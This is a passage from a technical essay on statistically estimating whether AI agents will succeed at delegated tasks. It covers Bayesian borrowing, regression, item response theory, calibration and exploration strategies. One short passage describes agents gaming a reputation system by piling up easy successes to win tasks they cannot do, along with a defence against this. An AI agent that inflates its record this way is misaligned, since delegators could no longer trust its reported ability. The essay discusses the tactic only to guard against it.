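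4. Use the prediction as the starting point, Beta(2.4, 5.6), and add the three successes and seven failures. The result is Beta(5.4, 12.6).

This posterior has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.105. It is as precise as the estimate of 0.576 and far more accurate. The averages in the example happen to suit this agent, but even an average of 40% on debugging would have led to an estimate of about 0.38, still much better than 0.576.

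In practice, the delegator would estimate the fraction in step 2 and the typical error in step 3 from agents with good records on both kinds of work. The limit of about eight trials applies whether the agent has completed 90 edits or 9,000, because more edits make the estimate of its editing ability more precise but leave the relationship between editing and debugging as uncertain as before. The main drawback is that the method needs other agents' results, and a poor estimate of the average moves every agent's prediction in the same wrong direction.

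### How much to borrow

Medical statisticians face much the same problem in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several kinds of cancer. The drug corresponds to the agent, and each cancer to a kind of task. Each cancer also has a reference rate, usually based on how well it responds to standard treatment, which corresponds to the average agent's success rate on that kind of task. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) describes some methods that borrow the raw response rates and others that borrow the increases over the reference rates, often in log-odds. Zhou and Ji consider borrowing the increases more appropriate when the reference rates differ substantially.

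Borrowing differences isn't always better than borrowing averages. *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials* (Ouma, Grayling and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in simulated trials where each disease had a treated group and a control group. Borrowing each group's average outcome worked better when the trials were small, probably because a difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either one. Borrowing the difference between the groups worked better in large trials, or when outcomes varied noticeably between diseases.

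Edits and long debugging jobs have very different success rates, which favours borrowing deviations rather than raw results. Short edits in two similar programming languages might have nearly the same success rate, in which case borrowing raw results would be simpler and require no data from other agents.

Three cancer trials show how much the right amount of borrowing can vary. In a trial of larotrectinib, the researchers pooled all 55 patients, who had 12 types of cancer, because the drug targets a genetic fault that drives all of those cancers. In a trial of vemurafenib, 8 of 19 patients with one kind of lung cancer responded, but only 1 of 26 with colorectal cancer who took the drug alone, so the overall rate of 21% describes neither group. In a trial of imatinib on ten kinds of sarcoma, one kind had only two patients, and neither responded. Two patients are too few to show that the drug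 never works for that kind, so it makes sense to move its estimated response rate towards the overall rate of 16%.

Zhou and Ji measured the risk in simulated trials with four cancers and 20 patients for each. The reference rate was 20%, and the drug raised it to 35% where it worked. They compared three strengths of borrowing, all applied to increases over the reference rate:

| Borrowing | Chance of detecting a benefit in a given cancer, when the drug works in all four | Chance of a false positive in the one cancer where it fails, when it works in the other three |
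|---|---|---|
| None | about 26% | 1.1% |
| Moderate | about 54% | 8.7% |
| Strong | about 80% | 33.9% |

So even a method that borrows deviations can miss an exception among similar kinds of task. A delegator could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent is better than average at long debugging because it is better than average at every other kind of programming.

Stricter standards of evidence reduce the false positives but also remove much of the benefit of borrowing. When Zhou and Ji limited the chance of any false positive to 5% in all six of their scenarios, strong borrowing detected a benefit only about 36% of the time when the drug worked everywhere. When one of the four cancers was an exception, strong borrowing detected real benefits less often than no borrowing (about 21% of the time, compared with 26%). If giving an agent a job it can't do would have serious consequences,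 a delegator should borrow lightly or test the agent more on the job itself.

A full hierarchical model is the general form of borrowing. It uses how much the deviations vary between groups to estimate how strongly to borrow, but a handful of groups provides little data for that estimate.

### Starting with no direct evidence

Borrowing ought to be most useful when an agent has never attempted a kind of task, such as the coding agent's first database migration. Xia and Wang's estimator fails in exactly this case. With no direct trials and B borrowed trials, it becomes

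(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o

The weight and the number of trials both cancel. One successful edit gives an estimate of 1 for database migration, whether β is 0.1 or 0.001. If edits and debugging jobs have equal weights, the coding agent's whole record gives an estimate of 0.84, its old average over all tasks. The weighted average that Bradshaw and colleagues use has the same flaw, because evidence from a single distant context counts in full when there is no closer evidence.

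Starting from Beta(1, 1) fixes the arithmetic by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the borrowed results. At a weight of 0.1, one borrowed success gives an estimate of 1.1/2.1 = 0.524, barely above the 0.5 estimated without any evidence. Twenty-four give 3.4/4.4 = 0.773, and 240 give 0.96. The estimate still approaches 1 as easy successes accumulate, so the delegator also needs to cap the borrowed record's total weight, as in the debugging example. A cap has no effect in the original formula, because the weight cancels whatever its size.

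Agents could exploit this borrowing by building a record on easy tasks to win tasks they cannot do. To prevent this, Xia and Wang require direct evidence, ignoring an agent's results on other skills until it has at least one trial on the skill being assessed. Of the four defences they tested, only this one worked, and they say it limits the problem without eliminating it.

The rule puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The coding agent would be treated as a newcomer on its first migration, despite its 84 earlier successes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some disadvantage of this sort is hard to avoid where participants can change their names for free. In its model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate, and anyone with a bad history can come back under a new name. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by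 accepting poor treatment at first. When players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Entry fees would let others trust newcomers immediately, but they would also exclude players who have little to gain.

Friedman and Resnick study whether players choose to behave well, whereas the coding agent lacks skill. Their result therefore applies mainly to open marketplaces where strangers offer agents under names they can discard. A company choosing among agents it runs itself knows each one's history, so it has much less reason to ignore related experience.

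Combined with a pessimistic score, the requirement for direct evidence can exclude newcomers because they never get a first trial. A less strict rule would cap the weight of borrowed evidence at the number of direct trials. After one migration, the coding agent's earlier record would count as one extra trial with an 84% success rate. Its estimate would be 0.71 if the migration succeeded and 0.46 if it failed. Under either rule, someone has to give the agent its first migration, and they should choose one where a failure would be easy to undo.

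## Predicting success from features of the task and the agent

A table of cells contains nothing about work the agent has never done. *Logistic regression* can fill that gap by estimating from past results how much each aspect of a trial matters. It describes a trial by its *features*, such as the type of task, the programming language and the available tools, and gives each feature a weight:

log-odds of success = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

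Each x is usually 1 if the trial has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and w₀ is the log-odds when every x is 0. The function σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) turns log-odds L into a probability. If an agent has fixed bugs in Python and written tests in Rust, the regression can predict how well it will fix bugs in Rust, a combination with no trials, by adding the weight for bug fixing to the weight for Rust.

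Regression greatly reduces the number of quantities to estimate. In the earlier example, six task types, four sets of tools, three prompt styles and two software versions made 144 cells per agent. A regression has only 12 weights, w₀ plus 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 others, because one option in each group serves as the reference point. With 20 agents there are 2,880 cells, but if the agents share those 12 weights and differ only in overall ability, 19 more weights are enough, for a total of 31. Ten thousand trials would average about 3.5 per cell, compared with more than 300 per weight.

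To use the regression, the delegator has to assume that effects add up on the log-odds scale. For example, a poor set of tools must lower every agent's log-odds of success by the same amount on every kind of task. Where this assumption fails badly, the regression gives confident but wrong predictions for some combinations of agent, task and tools.

### A prior on the weights

Suppose an agent has completed all three of its Rust tasks. The weight for Rust that fits this record best is infinite, and the regression then predicts certain success on the fourth. *Bayesian logistic regression* avoids this by giving each weight a prior, usually a normal distribution with some mean m and standard deviation s. The most probable weights are those that maximise

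log-probability of the record − Σ (w − m)² / (2s²)

The choice of m and s can matter as much as the data. For the coding agent's record, a regression with one feature, "this is a debugging job", gives these estimates:

| Prior for the debugging weight | Estimated success on debugging |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.33 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean −2.83, standard deviation 1 | 0.31 |

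Using a prior with a mean of 0 and a small standard deviation amounts to assuming that debugging is about as easy as editing. Ten trials are too few to outweigh that assumption, so the estimate moves towards the success rate on edits, as it did when the delegator borrowed raw results. The prior mean in the last row comes from the earlier averages for comparable agents, 85% on edits and 25% on debugging, which are 2.83 apart in log-odds. This prior pulls the agent's estimate towards that typical gap instead of towards no gap.

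Counting features one at a time is simpler than regression but riskier. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent's reusable instructions are to work in a given context. It multiplies the overall odds of success, for each feature, by how much more common that feature is among successes than among failures. Applied to the coding agent, this formula gives a 34% chance of success on a debugging job, close to the regression's answer. But if the record also labeled every debugging job "long" and every edit "short", the formula would count the same evidence twice and the estimate would fall to 5%. A regression would divide one effect between the two features and leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

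### Regression in earlier trust research

*LogitTrust* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2014) replaced the Beta count with a regression for wireless networks in which mobile devices provide services to one another with no central operator. A device predicts whether a provider will give satisfactory service from three features: how many neighbours share the provider's radio channel, how much traffic the provider is handling, and the price on offer. Each provider has its own weight for each feature.

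In one simulation the provider succeeded 30% of the time. Its Beta score settled near 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for selection, so no device ever used it. The regression identified many of the occasions when conditions suited the provider, and devices that relied on the regression got good service at well above the average rate. The test favoured the regression, because the researchers generated the outcomes from the same logistic formula they then fitted. They also gave the method some protection against false reports from other devices. In the most hostile setting, where strangers always lied, the regression beat the Beta score only if the device ignored them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) later added a filter in *CATrust* to remove dishonest reports even when most reporters are dishonest.

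According to *A non-biased trust model for wireless mesh networks* (2017), LogitTrust is sensitive to sampling bias and needs more samples to give stable results. Both weaknesses are expected in a regression with no prior on its weights, but adding a prior helps only with the need for more samples. Delegators create sampling bias whenever they choose which tasks to hand over. If they give the coding agent only the debugging jobs that look easy, the weight for debugging will be too favourable for jobs that look harder. Recording how hard each job looked beforehand and using that as a feature removes much of the problem, but delegators still have to hand over some hard-looking jobs.

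A *Gaussian process* treats the quantity of interest as a smooth function over a space of tasks, without separate weights. Results on one task shift the estimates for nearby tasks most. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) used a Gaussian process to predict how much people trust a robot, placing tasks in the space according to the words that describe them. They also built a neural network and a hybrid of the two, and the hybrid predicted best.

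Soh and colleagues based their models on an experiment in which 32 people rated their trust in a household robot and a simulated self-driving car before and after seeing two demonstrations. After the household robot's demonstrations, trust in the demonstrated task differed from trust in another task by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale if the two tasks were in the same category, and by 1.78 points if they were not. After a successful demonstration, trust also transferred better to easier household tasks than to harder ones. The experiment measured what people believe, which may differ from what the robot can do. Still, it makes sense to transfer trust more readily to easier tasks, because an agent that can do a hard task can usually do an easier one. A regression can use that fact if it includes a numerical measure of difficulty.

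### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, supplies such a number. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, both on the log-odds scale:

probability of success = σ(θ − β)

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success. In regression terms, each agent and each task has its own weight, and the task's weight is subtracted from the agent's.

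Suppose a delegator's prior for an agent's ability is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the agent fails a task of difficulty 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that failure, 1 − σ(θ − 0.5). Setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives the most probable ability:

θ = 1.5 − σ(θ − 0.5)

The solution is about 0.90, since σ(0.40) is 0.60. Predicted success on a harder task, of difficulty 2.5, falls from σ(−1.0) = 0.27 to σ(−1.6) = 0.17. The same calculation covers the other possible results:

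| Result | Most probable ability | Predicted success, difficulty 0.5 | Predicted success, difficulty 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Fails at difficulty 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Succeeds at difficulty 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Fails at difficulty 2.5 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Succeeds at difficulty 2.5 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The failure on the easy task lowers the ability estimate by 0.60 and the failure on the hard task lowers it by only 0.23, whereas a Beta count would treat both failures alike. The drops differ because the delegator expected the agent to pass the easy task and fail the hard one. An agent therefore can't build up a high score on trivial tasks, because each further success was almost certain and barely moves the estimate.

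These predictions use only the most probable ability. A careful delegator should average over the whole distribution of abilities, which moves the predictions towards 50%. With averaging, the failure on the easier task lowers the prediction for the harder one from 0.30 to 0.20.

Task difficulties are also estimated from results. A task is rated hard if able agents fail it, so a task that no agent has attempted has no difficulty estimate.

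### Predicting results on coding benchmarks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the difficulty of a new task from its features. They used public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, which consist of real software issues, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, and GSO, where the agent has to make a program run faster. The method has three steps:

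1. Fit an ability for every agent and a difficulty for every task to the past results.
2. Describe each task by features. Some are ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how hard a solution is to verify. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates, for example, how large it is. The other features are an *embedding*, a long list of numbers with which a language model represents a text.
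3. Fit a linear regression from these features to the difficulties, with a penalty on large weights that is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero.

An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its model and one for its scaffold. This gives a prediction for a new pairing of model and scaffold, as long as the data include each of them in other pairings.

Ge and colleagues score the predictions by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

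| New element | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
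| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The baseline for new tasks is a single reliability score, the agent's average success rate on other tasks. Using features of the task clearly improves on this baseline on all four benchmarks. The oracle is an item response model fitted to data that include the results it predicts, so no real method can be expected to match it.

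New pairings are much easier to predict than new tasks, because other agents' attempts have already shown which tasks are hard. Even the baseline for new pairings, each task's average success rate across other agents, scores above 0.83. An entirely new benchmark is the hardest case. The table shows its predictions from the ratings alone, which did better than the embeddings or the two together. A delegator with an unfamiliar kind of work is closest to this case, where an AUC of about 0.7 makes the predictions a rough guide at best.

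Some of the features also come from material that a delegator won't have. The ratings and embeddings for the main results used the reference solution, and someone who has the solution doesn't need to delegate the task. Ge and colleagues repeated the test for new tasks with ratings from less information:

| Information behind the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
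|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no task features | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Also the existing code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Also the tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Also the reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

A delegator usually has the first two kinds of information and sometimes has the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the problem statement alone gives a little over half of the full improvement over the baseline. On GSO it gives none, perhaps because a request to speed up a function reveals little about how hard that will be.

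Even these figures probably overstate how well the method would work for someone with a single agent. The AUC compares successes and failures across many agents, from ones built on GPT-3.5 to the strongest of early 2026, so it partly measures how well the formula separates weak agents from strong ones. The baseline can therefore reach 0.718 without using any information about the task. For one agent, the baseline gives every task the same score, so its AUC would be exactly 0.5. Ge and colleagues don't report AUC for each agent separately, which would measure how well the predictions sort tasks for an agent a delegator already uses.

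### Ranking and calibration

Deciding whether to delegate a task requires knowing how likely the agent is to succeed, as well as how the task ranks against others. Predictions are *calibrated* if, for example, tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. A predictor that assigns the two halves probabilities of 60% and 20% has an AUC of about 0.71, and so does one that assigns them 90% and 50%. With the savings and losses used earlier, delegating a task is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. Someone using the second predictor would therefore delegate the first half of the tasks and lose, on average, as much on each of them as one success saves. An AUC of 0.71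 can also come from perfectly calibrated predictions, like those of the first predictor, if outcomes depend heavily on luck.

The method of Ge and colleagues is likely to be overconfident on new tasks because it inserts the predicted difficulty into σ(θ − β) as if it were the true difficulty. Suppose the error in predicted difficulty has a standard deviation of 2, somewhat less than the 2.41 that Hardy and colleagues found for task difficulty itself. Among tasks with a predicted 90% chance of success, some would be much harder than predicted and some much easier, but the easier ones could gain at most ten percentage points, so the average success rate would be only about 80%. Averaging over the error would correct this without changing the order of the predictions, so the AUC would stay the same. Ge and colleagues give no measure of calibration that would show how large the problem is.

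A delegator can check calibration with their own results. They group past predictions into bands, such as 75% to 85%, and compare each band's average prediction with its actual success rate. About 62 trials in that band would measure the rate to within 10 percentage points. With fewer trials, it is better to fit one correction to all of them:

corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

A value of *b* below 1 pulls overconfident predictions towards the middle, and changing *a* shifts them all up or down. Because the correction has only these two numbers to fit, a few dozen trials can noticeably improve the predictions. It should be fitted on trials that were not used to fit the original weights, and it needs refitting when the kind of work changes.

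### Whether model and scaffold effects add up

Ge and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability is the sum of independent contributions from its model and its scaffold, whereas Hardy and colleagues find strong interactions between the two. These findings can't both be exactly right, but the analyses differ in what they could detect.

Two results from Ge and colleagues appear to support a simple sum. The sum predicted randomly held-out results almost as well as a separate ability for every agent did, with a loss in AUC of at most 0.005. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, model abilities estimated from all the data had a correlation of 0.974 with those estimated only from agents that use the Terminus 2 scaffold.

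However, two of the four benchmarks run every model in the same scaffold, so their data can't show an interaction between model and scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average model appears in about three scaffolds. Across all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, and the estimate for each of these includes any effect specific to its one pairing. If a scaffold appears only with a strong model that happens to suit it, the regression attributes the benefit of that match to the scaffold. Ge and colleagues suggest that the small number of scaffolds per model may explain the high correlation.

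AUC is also not very sensitive to interactions between agents and tasks. Estimated abilities run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the top three models lie within 0.33 of each other. An interaction of 0.5 would move a success rate from 50% to 62% and could easily reverse the order of the top three, but it would hardly affect the AUC, because most comparisons involve agents or tasks that are much further apart.

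The kind of work may also explain some of the disagreement. Hardy and colleagues found the least agreement between scaffolds on operating websites, which none of Ge's benchmarks tests. But they found that scaffolds also affect how models rank on software repair, so the effect extends to coding. Ge and colleagues expect the sum to become less accurate as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

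The sum is a reasonable first guess for an agent with no record, and a poor way to choose between two strong ones. A delegator can keep it as the starting point and add a term for each pairing:

ability = model + scaffold + pairing

A normal prior centred on zero keeps the pairing term small until the agent's own trials provide evidence for a larger value. A proper test would run many models in many scaffolds on the same tasks and score each prediction by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which rewards calibration as well as correct ranking.

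### Agents whose order reverses

A pairing term still leaves each agent with one ability. In the formula σ(θ − β), whichever agent has the higher θ has the better chance on every task, however easy or hard. This can't describe the coding agent and rival C, whose order reverses between edits and debugging. Fitting one ability per agent and one difficulty per kind of task, with equal weight on all four success rates, gives:

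| | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, edits | 90% | 81% |
| Coding agent, debugging | 30% | 48% |
| Rival C, edits | 70% | 83% |
| Rival C, debugging | 70% | 52% |

The fitted model puts rival C slightly ahead of the coding agent on both kinds of work, so it misses the coding agent's advantage on edits. More trials in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

Many versions of item response theory also give each task a *discrimination*, a positive number that multiplies θ − β. A high value means that the task separates strong agents from weak ones sharply. It changes how far apart two agents are on that task but never which one is ahead, so it doesn't solve this problem either. Three other kinds of term can:

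- *A term for each agent and kind of task.* Adding 0.76 to the coding agent's log-odds on edits and to rival C's on debugging, and subtracting it in the other two cases, reproduces all four rates. With 20 agents and six kinds of task, this takes 95 extra numbers.
- *A slope for each agent*, so that log-odds = θ − slope × β. If edits have a difficulty of −1 and debugging has +1, the coding agent has an ability of 0.67 and a slope of 1.52, while rival C has 0.85 and a slope of 0. This takes one extra number per agent, but it can represent only reversals that follow difficulty.
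- *A second ability.* Each agent has two abilities, and each kind of task draws on them in its own proportions. For the same 20 agents and six kinds of task, this adds about 26 numbers, and it can represent an agent that is good with databases and bad with graphics.

Giving each combination of agent and kind of task its own term makes the regression resemble a table of cells, to a degree set by the prior on those terms. With a very narrow prior around zero, the regression ranks the agents in the same order for every task. With a very wide one, the estimate for each cell depends almost entirely on that cell's own trials. Fitting the width to the data is the hierarchical version of borrowing, and it works better here than in a small basket trial because 20 agents and six kinds of task give 120 combinations from which to estimate how much the terms vary. If the delegator knows why agents differ,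 one feature can replace many terms. For instance, a single weight for "the task needs a web browser and the agent has none" would cover every agent and every kind of task.

### Learning while delegating

The regressions above learn from a fixed record, but a delegator's choices determine which results it sees next. The earlier version of Thompson sampling drew a success rate for each agent from its Beta posterior. *Linear Thompson sampling* instead draws one set of regression weights from their posterior, predicts each agent's result with those weights, and picks the agent with the highest prediction. If an agent's features have appeared in few trials, its predictions vary widely between draws, so the method sometimes picks it.

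*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) uses a regression to assign parts of a task to six small language models, called workers. Each worker first answers 55,676 test questions, or *probes*. A worker's estimated chance of success on a new subtask starts as its success rate on the probes, with far more weight on those whose embeddings resemble the subtask's. The regression then adds a correction, a weighted sum of 4,096 features that combine the subtask's embedding with a summary of the probes the worker passed. The feature weights are the same for all workers, so a result from one worker also changes the predictions for the others, and a new worker adds no new weights.

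After each result, ordinary Bayesian linear regression updates the weights. With a single feature x, a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 for its weight, and noise variance v, the weight's posterior mean after one trial is

(x × surprise / v) / (1 + x² / v)

where the surprise is the actual outcome minus the starting estimate. Suppose x is 0.1, the starting estimate is 0.60 and the trial succeeds, so that the surprise is 0.40. A pass/fail outcome with a 60% chance has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With that value for v, the mean is 0.16 and the next estimate for the same kind of subtask is 0.616. Wu and Lu set v to 0.01. In this small example the estimate would jump to 0.80, because the formula treats one result as 24 times as informative as it is. The formula can also predict values below 0 or above 1. Such scores may still pick good workers, but a delegator can't use them as probabilities.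 A logistic version avoids the second problem at the cost of an approximate update.

Learning from use raised the average score slightly on 1,927 held-out examples from eight benchmarks, from 51.3 before any updates to 52.9 after 15,000. Wu and Lu don't compare this with learning one overall correction per worker, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on task features.

A separate test of the probes suggests that features help mainly with familiar kinds of work. Choosing a worker by similarity gave 70.2% correct answers on questions from the same sources as the probes, compared with 68.3% for always using the best worker. When the probes included nothing from a question's source, the figures were 75.5% and 75.3%, respectively.

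The probes are also expensive for agents that do long jobs. Running an agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. At that rate, 55,676 trials would cost $39,000 to $56,000 for each new agent.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for building whole systems of agents around this sort of calculation. They think the software that coordinates the agents should reason by Bayes' rule, because it chooses which agent to call, when to stop and when to ask a person, but that the language models themselves need not. For each agent, the software would keep a posterior over the parameters that link task features to success, and weigh the predicted chance of success against the cost. For example, if a success is worth $20, an agent with an 85% chance that costs $4 has an expected value of 0.85 × 20 − 4 = $13, while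 one with a 75% chance that costs $1 has an expected value of $14. The second agent is the better choice even though it is less likely to succeed, but this comparison is reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated. They therefore want benchmarks to report calibration alongside task success.

They offer design patterns but no experiments, and they concede that simple prompting works well for short tasks where errors are easy to correct. Other methods can also balance exploration against cost without a posterior. The case for using one is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and the coordinator has several options besides delegating, such as requesting another check.

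Papamarkou and colleagues also warn that such a coordinator becomes overconfident if it treats related evidence as independent. Suppose the agent with a prior ability of 1.5 fails three versions of one task, all of difficulty 0.5. If the three failures count as independent, the most probable ability falls to 0.21 and the predicted success on a task of difficulty 2.5 falls to 0.09. If the versions are so alike that the agent would always pass or fail them together, they provide only as much evidence as one trial, and the correct figures are still 0.90 and 0.17. As one remedy, they suggest raising the probability of each result to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule. A power of one-third gives the right answer here, but in practice the delegator has to estimate how closely the trials are related.

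## Gathering evidence when trials are few

Trials cost money and take time, and some end in failed jobs. A delegator who can run only ten trials of a new agent has to choose them carefully.

### Choosing the most informative task

*Computerised adaptive testing*, a method from psychology, picks each question in an exam according to the answers so far. Ge and colleagues adapted it to coding agents, using the item response formula in which an agent's chance of success, p, depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. A small rise δ in ability raises p by about p(1 − p) × δ, while the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p). The information that one trial gives about ability is the square of that sensitivity divided by the variance:

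information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

Information from independent trials adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, or about 12 percentage points near a 50% success rate, therefore requires total information of 4.

| Agent's chance of success on each task | Information per trial | Trials for a standard error of 0.5 |
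|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | about 19 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 44 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.0196 | about 204 |

A task that the agent almost always passes teaches little because everyone already expects the pass.

Ge and colleagues tried the method on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out agents, each combining a model and a scaffold that also appeared in other agents. They compared three procedures:

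- random tasks, starting from a vague prior with a standard deviation of 3
- the most informative task each time, starting from the same vague prior
- the most informative task each time, starting from a prior centred on the sum of the model's and scaffold's known abilities

The agent's ability was re-estimated after every result and compared with the estimate from the full benchmark. The informed prior had an average error of 0.79 before the agent had attempted any tasks. Random testing needed about 10 tasks to match that error, and the three procedures had converged by about 40 tasks.

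An error of 0.79 is still large, equal to the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1, so the prior gives about as much information as four tasks at the ideal difficulty. A full run of 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so skipping ten tasks saves only $7 to $10. The saving would matter more if each task took a day or needed an expert to check it. Stopping after 40 tasks saves more than 90% of the cost of a full run, whichever procedure the tester uses.

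The method also needs a difficulty estimate for every task, which a company's own backlog of bugs usually lacks.

### Testing the work that matters

The formula p(1 − p) measures how much a trial reveals about general ability. A delegator may care more about one kind of work, on which the agent could be much better or worse than its general ability suggests.

Suppose the delegator's uncertainty about an agent's general ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's success on long debugging jobs differs from the general prediction by a further amount, also with a standard deviation of 1. The combined uncertainty about debugging is then √2, or about 1.41. Sixteen benchmark tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, would cut the variance of general ability from 1 to 0.2 but wouldn't reduce the variance specific to debugging, so the uncertainty about debugging would fall only to √1.2,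 or about 1.10. Sixteen debugging jobs with a 30% chance of success would reduce it to about 0.51. If the chance of success were only 10%, each job would be much less informative, but 16 of them would still reduce the uncertainty to about 0.72.

More evidence is also useless if it can't change what the delegator does. Suppose the coding agent's break-even point is 80% and the delegator can run ten more trials. The agent's record on edits gives Beta(82, 10), and ten straight failures would lower the mean only to 0.804, although such a run would suggest that the agent had changed. Its debugging record gives Beta(4, 8), and ten straight successes would raise the mean only to 0.636. Neither set of ten trials could reverse the current decision. On database migration, which the agent has never tried, four successes from a uniform prior would bring the mean to 0.833. The delegator should use the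 ten trials on migration if there will be enough migrations to justify the effort.

### Agents that never get another chance

In ordinary use, a delegator sees results only for the agents they choose, so early bad luck can leave a good agent permanently underrated. This happened in the earlier example, where a delegator using a pessimistic score passed over agent P, which succeeds at 70% of jobs, for agent Q, which succeeds at 50%.

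The plain average can do the same. If a delegator tries each agent once and then always uses the one with the higher average, there is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that P fails its first job and Q succeeds. P's average is then 0, while Q's stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the delegator never uses P again. This lowers the expected number of successes by at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on every later job.

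Selective use also distorts the recorded averages. If P gets a second job only when it completes the first, its recorded success rate will be 0% with probability 0.30, 50% with probability 0.21 and 100% with probability 0.49. That averages 59.5%, although P succeeds 70% of the time. A Beta posterior still validly summarizes what the delegator knows, provided the choice of agent depended only on recorded results, but it stays wide for an agent that is rarely chosen.

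In the delegation experiment by Choi and colleagues, the language models that settled on one agent too early did so even though the prompt reminded them that a peer with few attempts might be "underexplored". In a separate experiment on graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

The researchers then tested how much help a model needs by having Qwen2.5-7B choose between two peers, one that succeeds 60% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. They counted a run as stuck if the model mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds.

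| How the choice was made | Runs stuck on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.0% |
| Prompt with the UCB formula | 23.3% |
| Prompt with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |
| UCB alone, without a language model | 0% |

UCB is the optimistic rule from the discussion of separate counts. With the calculator, the model lost about half as many successes as with the prompt alone. A delegating agent can therefore use ordinary code for the arithmetic and the language model for reading the task.

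### The price of exploration

The version of UCB that Choi and colleagues used scores each agent as

average + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far across all agents and n is the agent's own number. Suppose P has failed both its trials and Q keeps succeeding at half of its jobs. P's score overtakes Q's once the two have ten trials between them, so P gets its third chance fairly soon.

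Whether to give P that chance depends on how much work is still to come. Starting from a flat prior, P's two failures give Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 0.25. If the delegator is sure that Q's rate is 0.5, giving P ten jobs instead of Q loses an expected 10 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 2.5 successes. P would need at least seven successes in those ten jobs for its estimated rate to exceed Q's, and the probability of that is only 7%. Averaged over all possible results, the option to switch adds about 0.0087 expected successes per later job. The experiment makes up for the expected loss only if at least about 290 more jobs of the same kind will follow, or somewhat fewer if the delegator can stop early when P does badly.

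A better prior changes this a lot. If comparable agents succeed at about 60% of such jobs, the delegator might start P at Beta(6, 4). Two failures then leave Beta(6, 6), with a mean of 0.5. P now looks as good as Q, so giving it the next job doesn't lower the expected chance of success.

Besides trying P on jobs that are easy to undo, a delegator can give the same job to both P and the favourite and use only the favourite's result. If P fails, the delegator loses only the resources used for the extra run and the time spent judging it, as long as P works on a separate copy and can't send emails or change live data. Because both agents do the same job, an unusually hard one doesn't make P look worse than the favourite.

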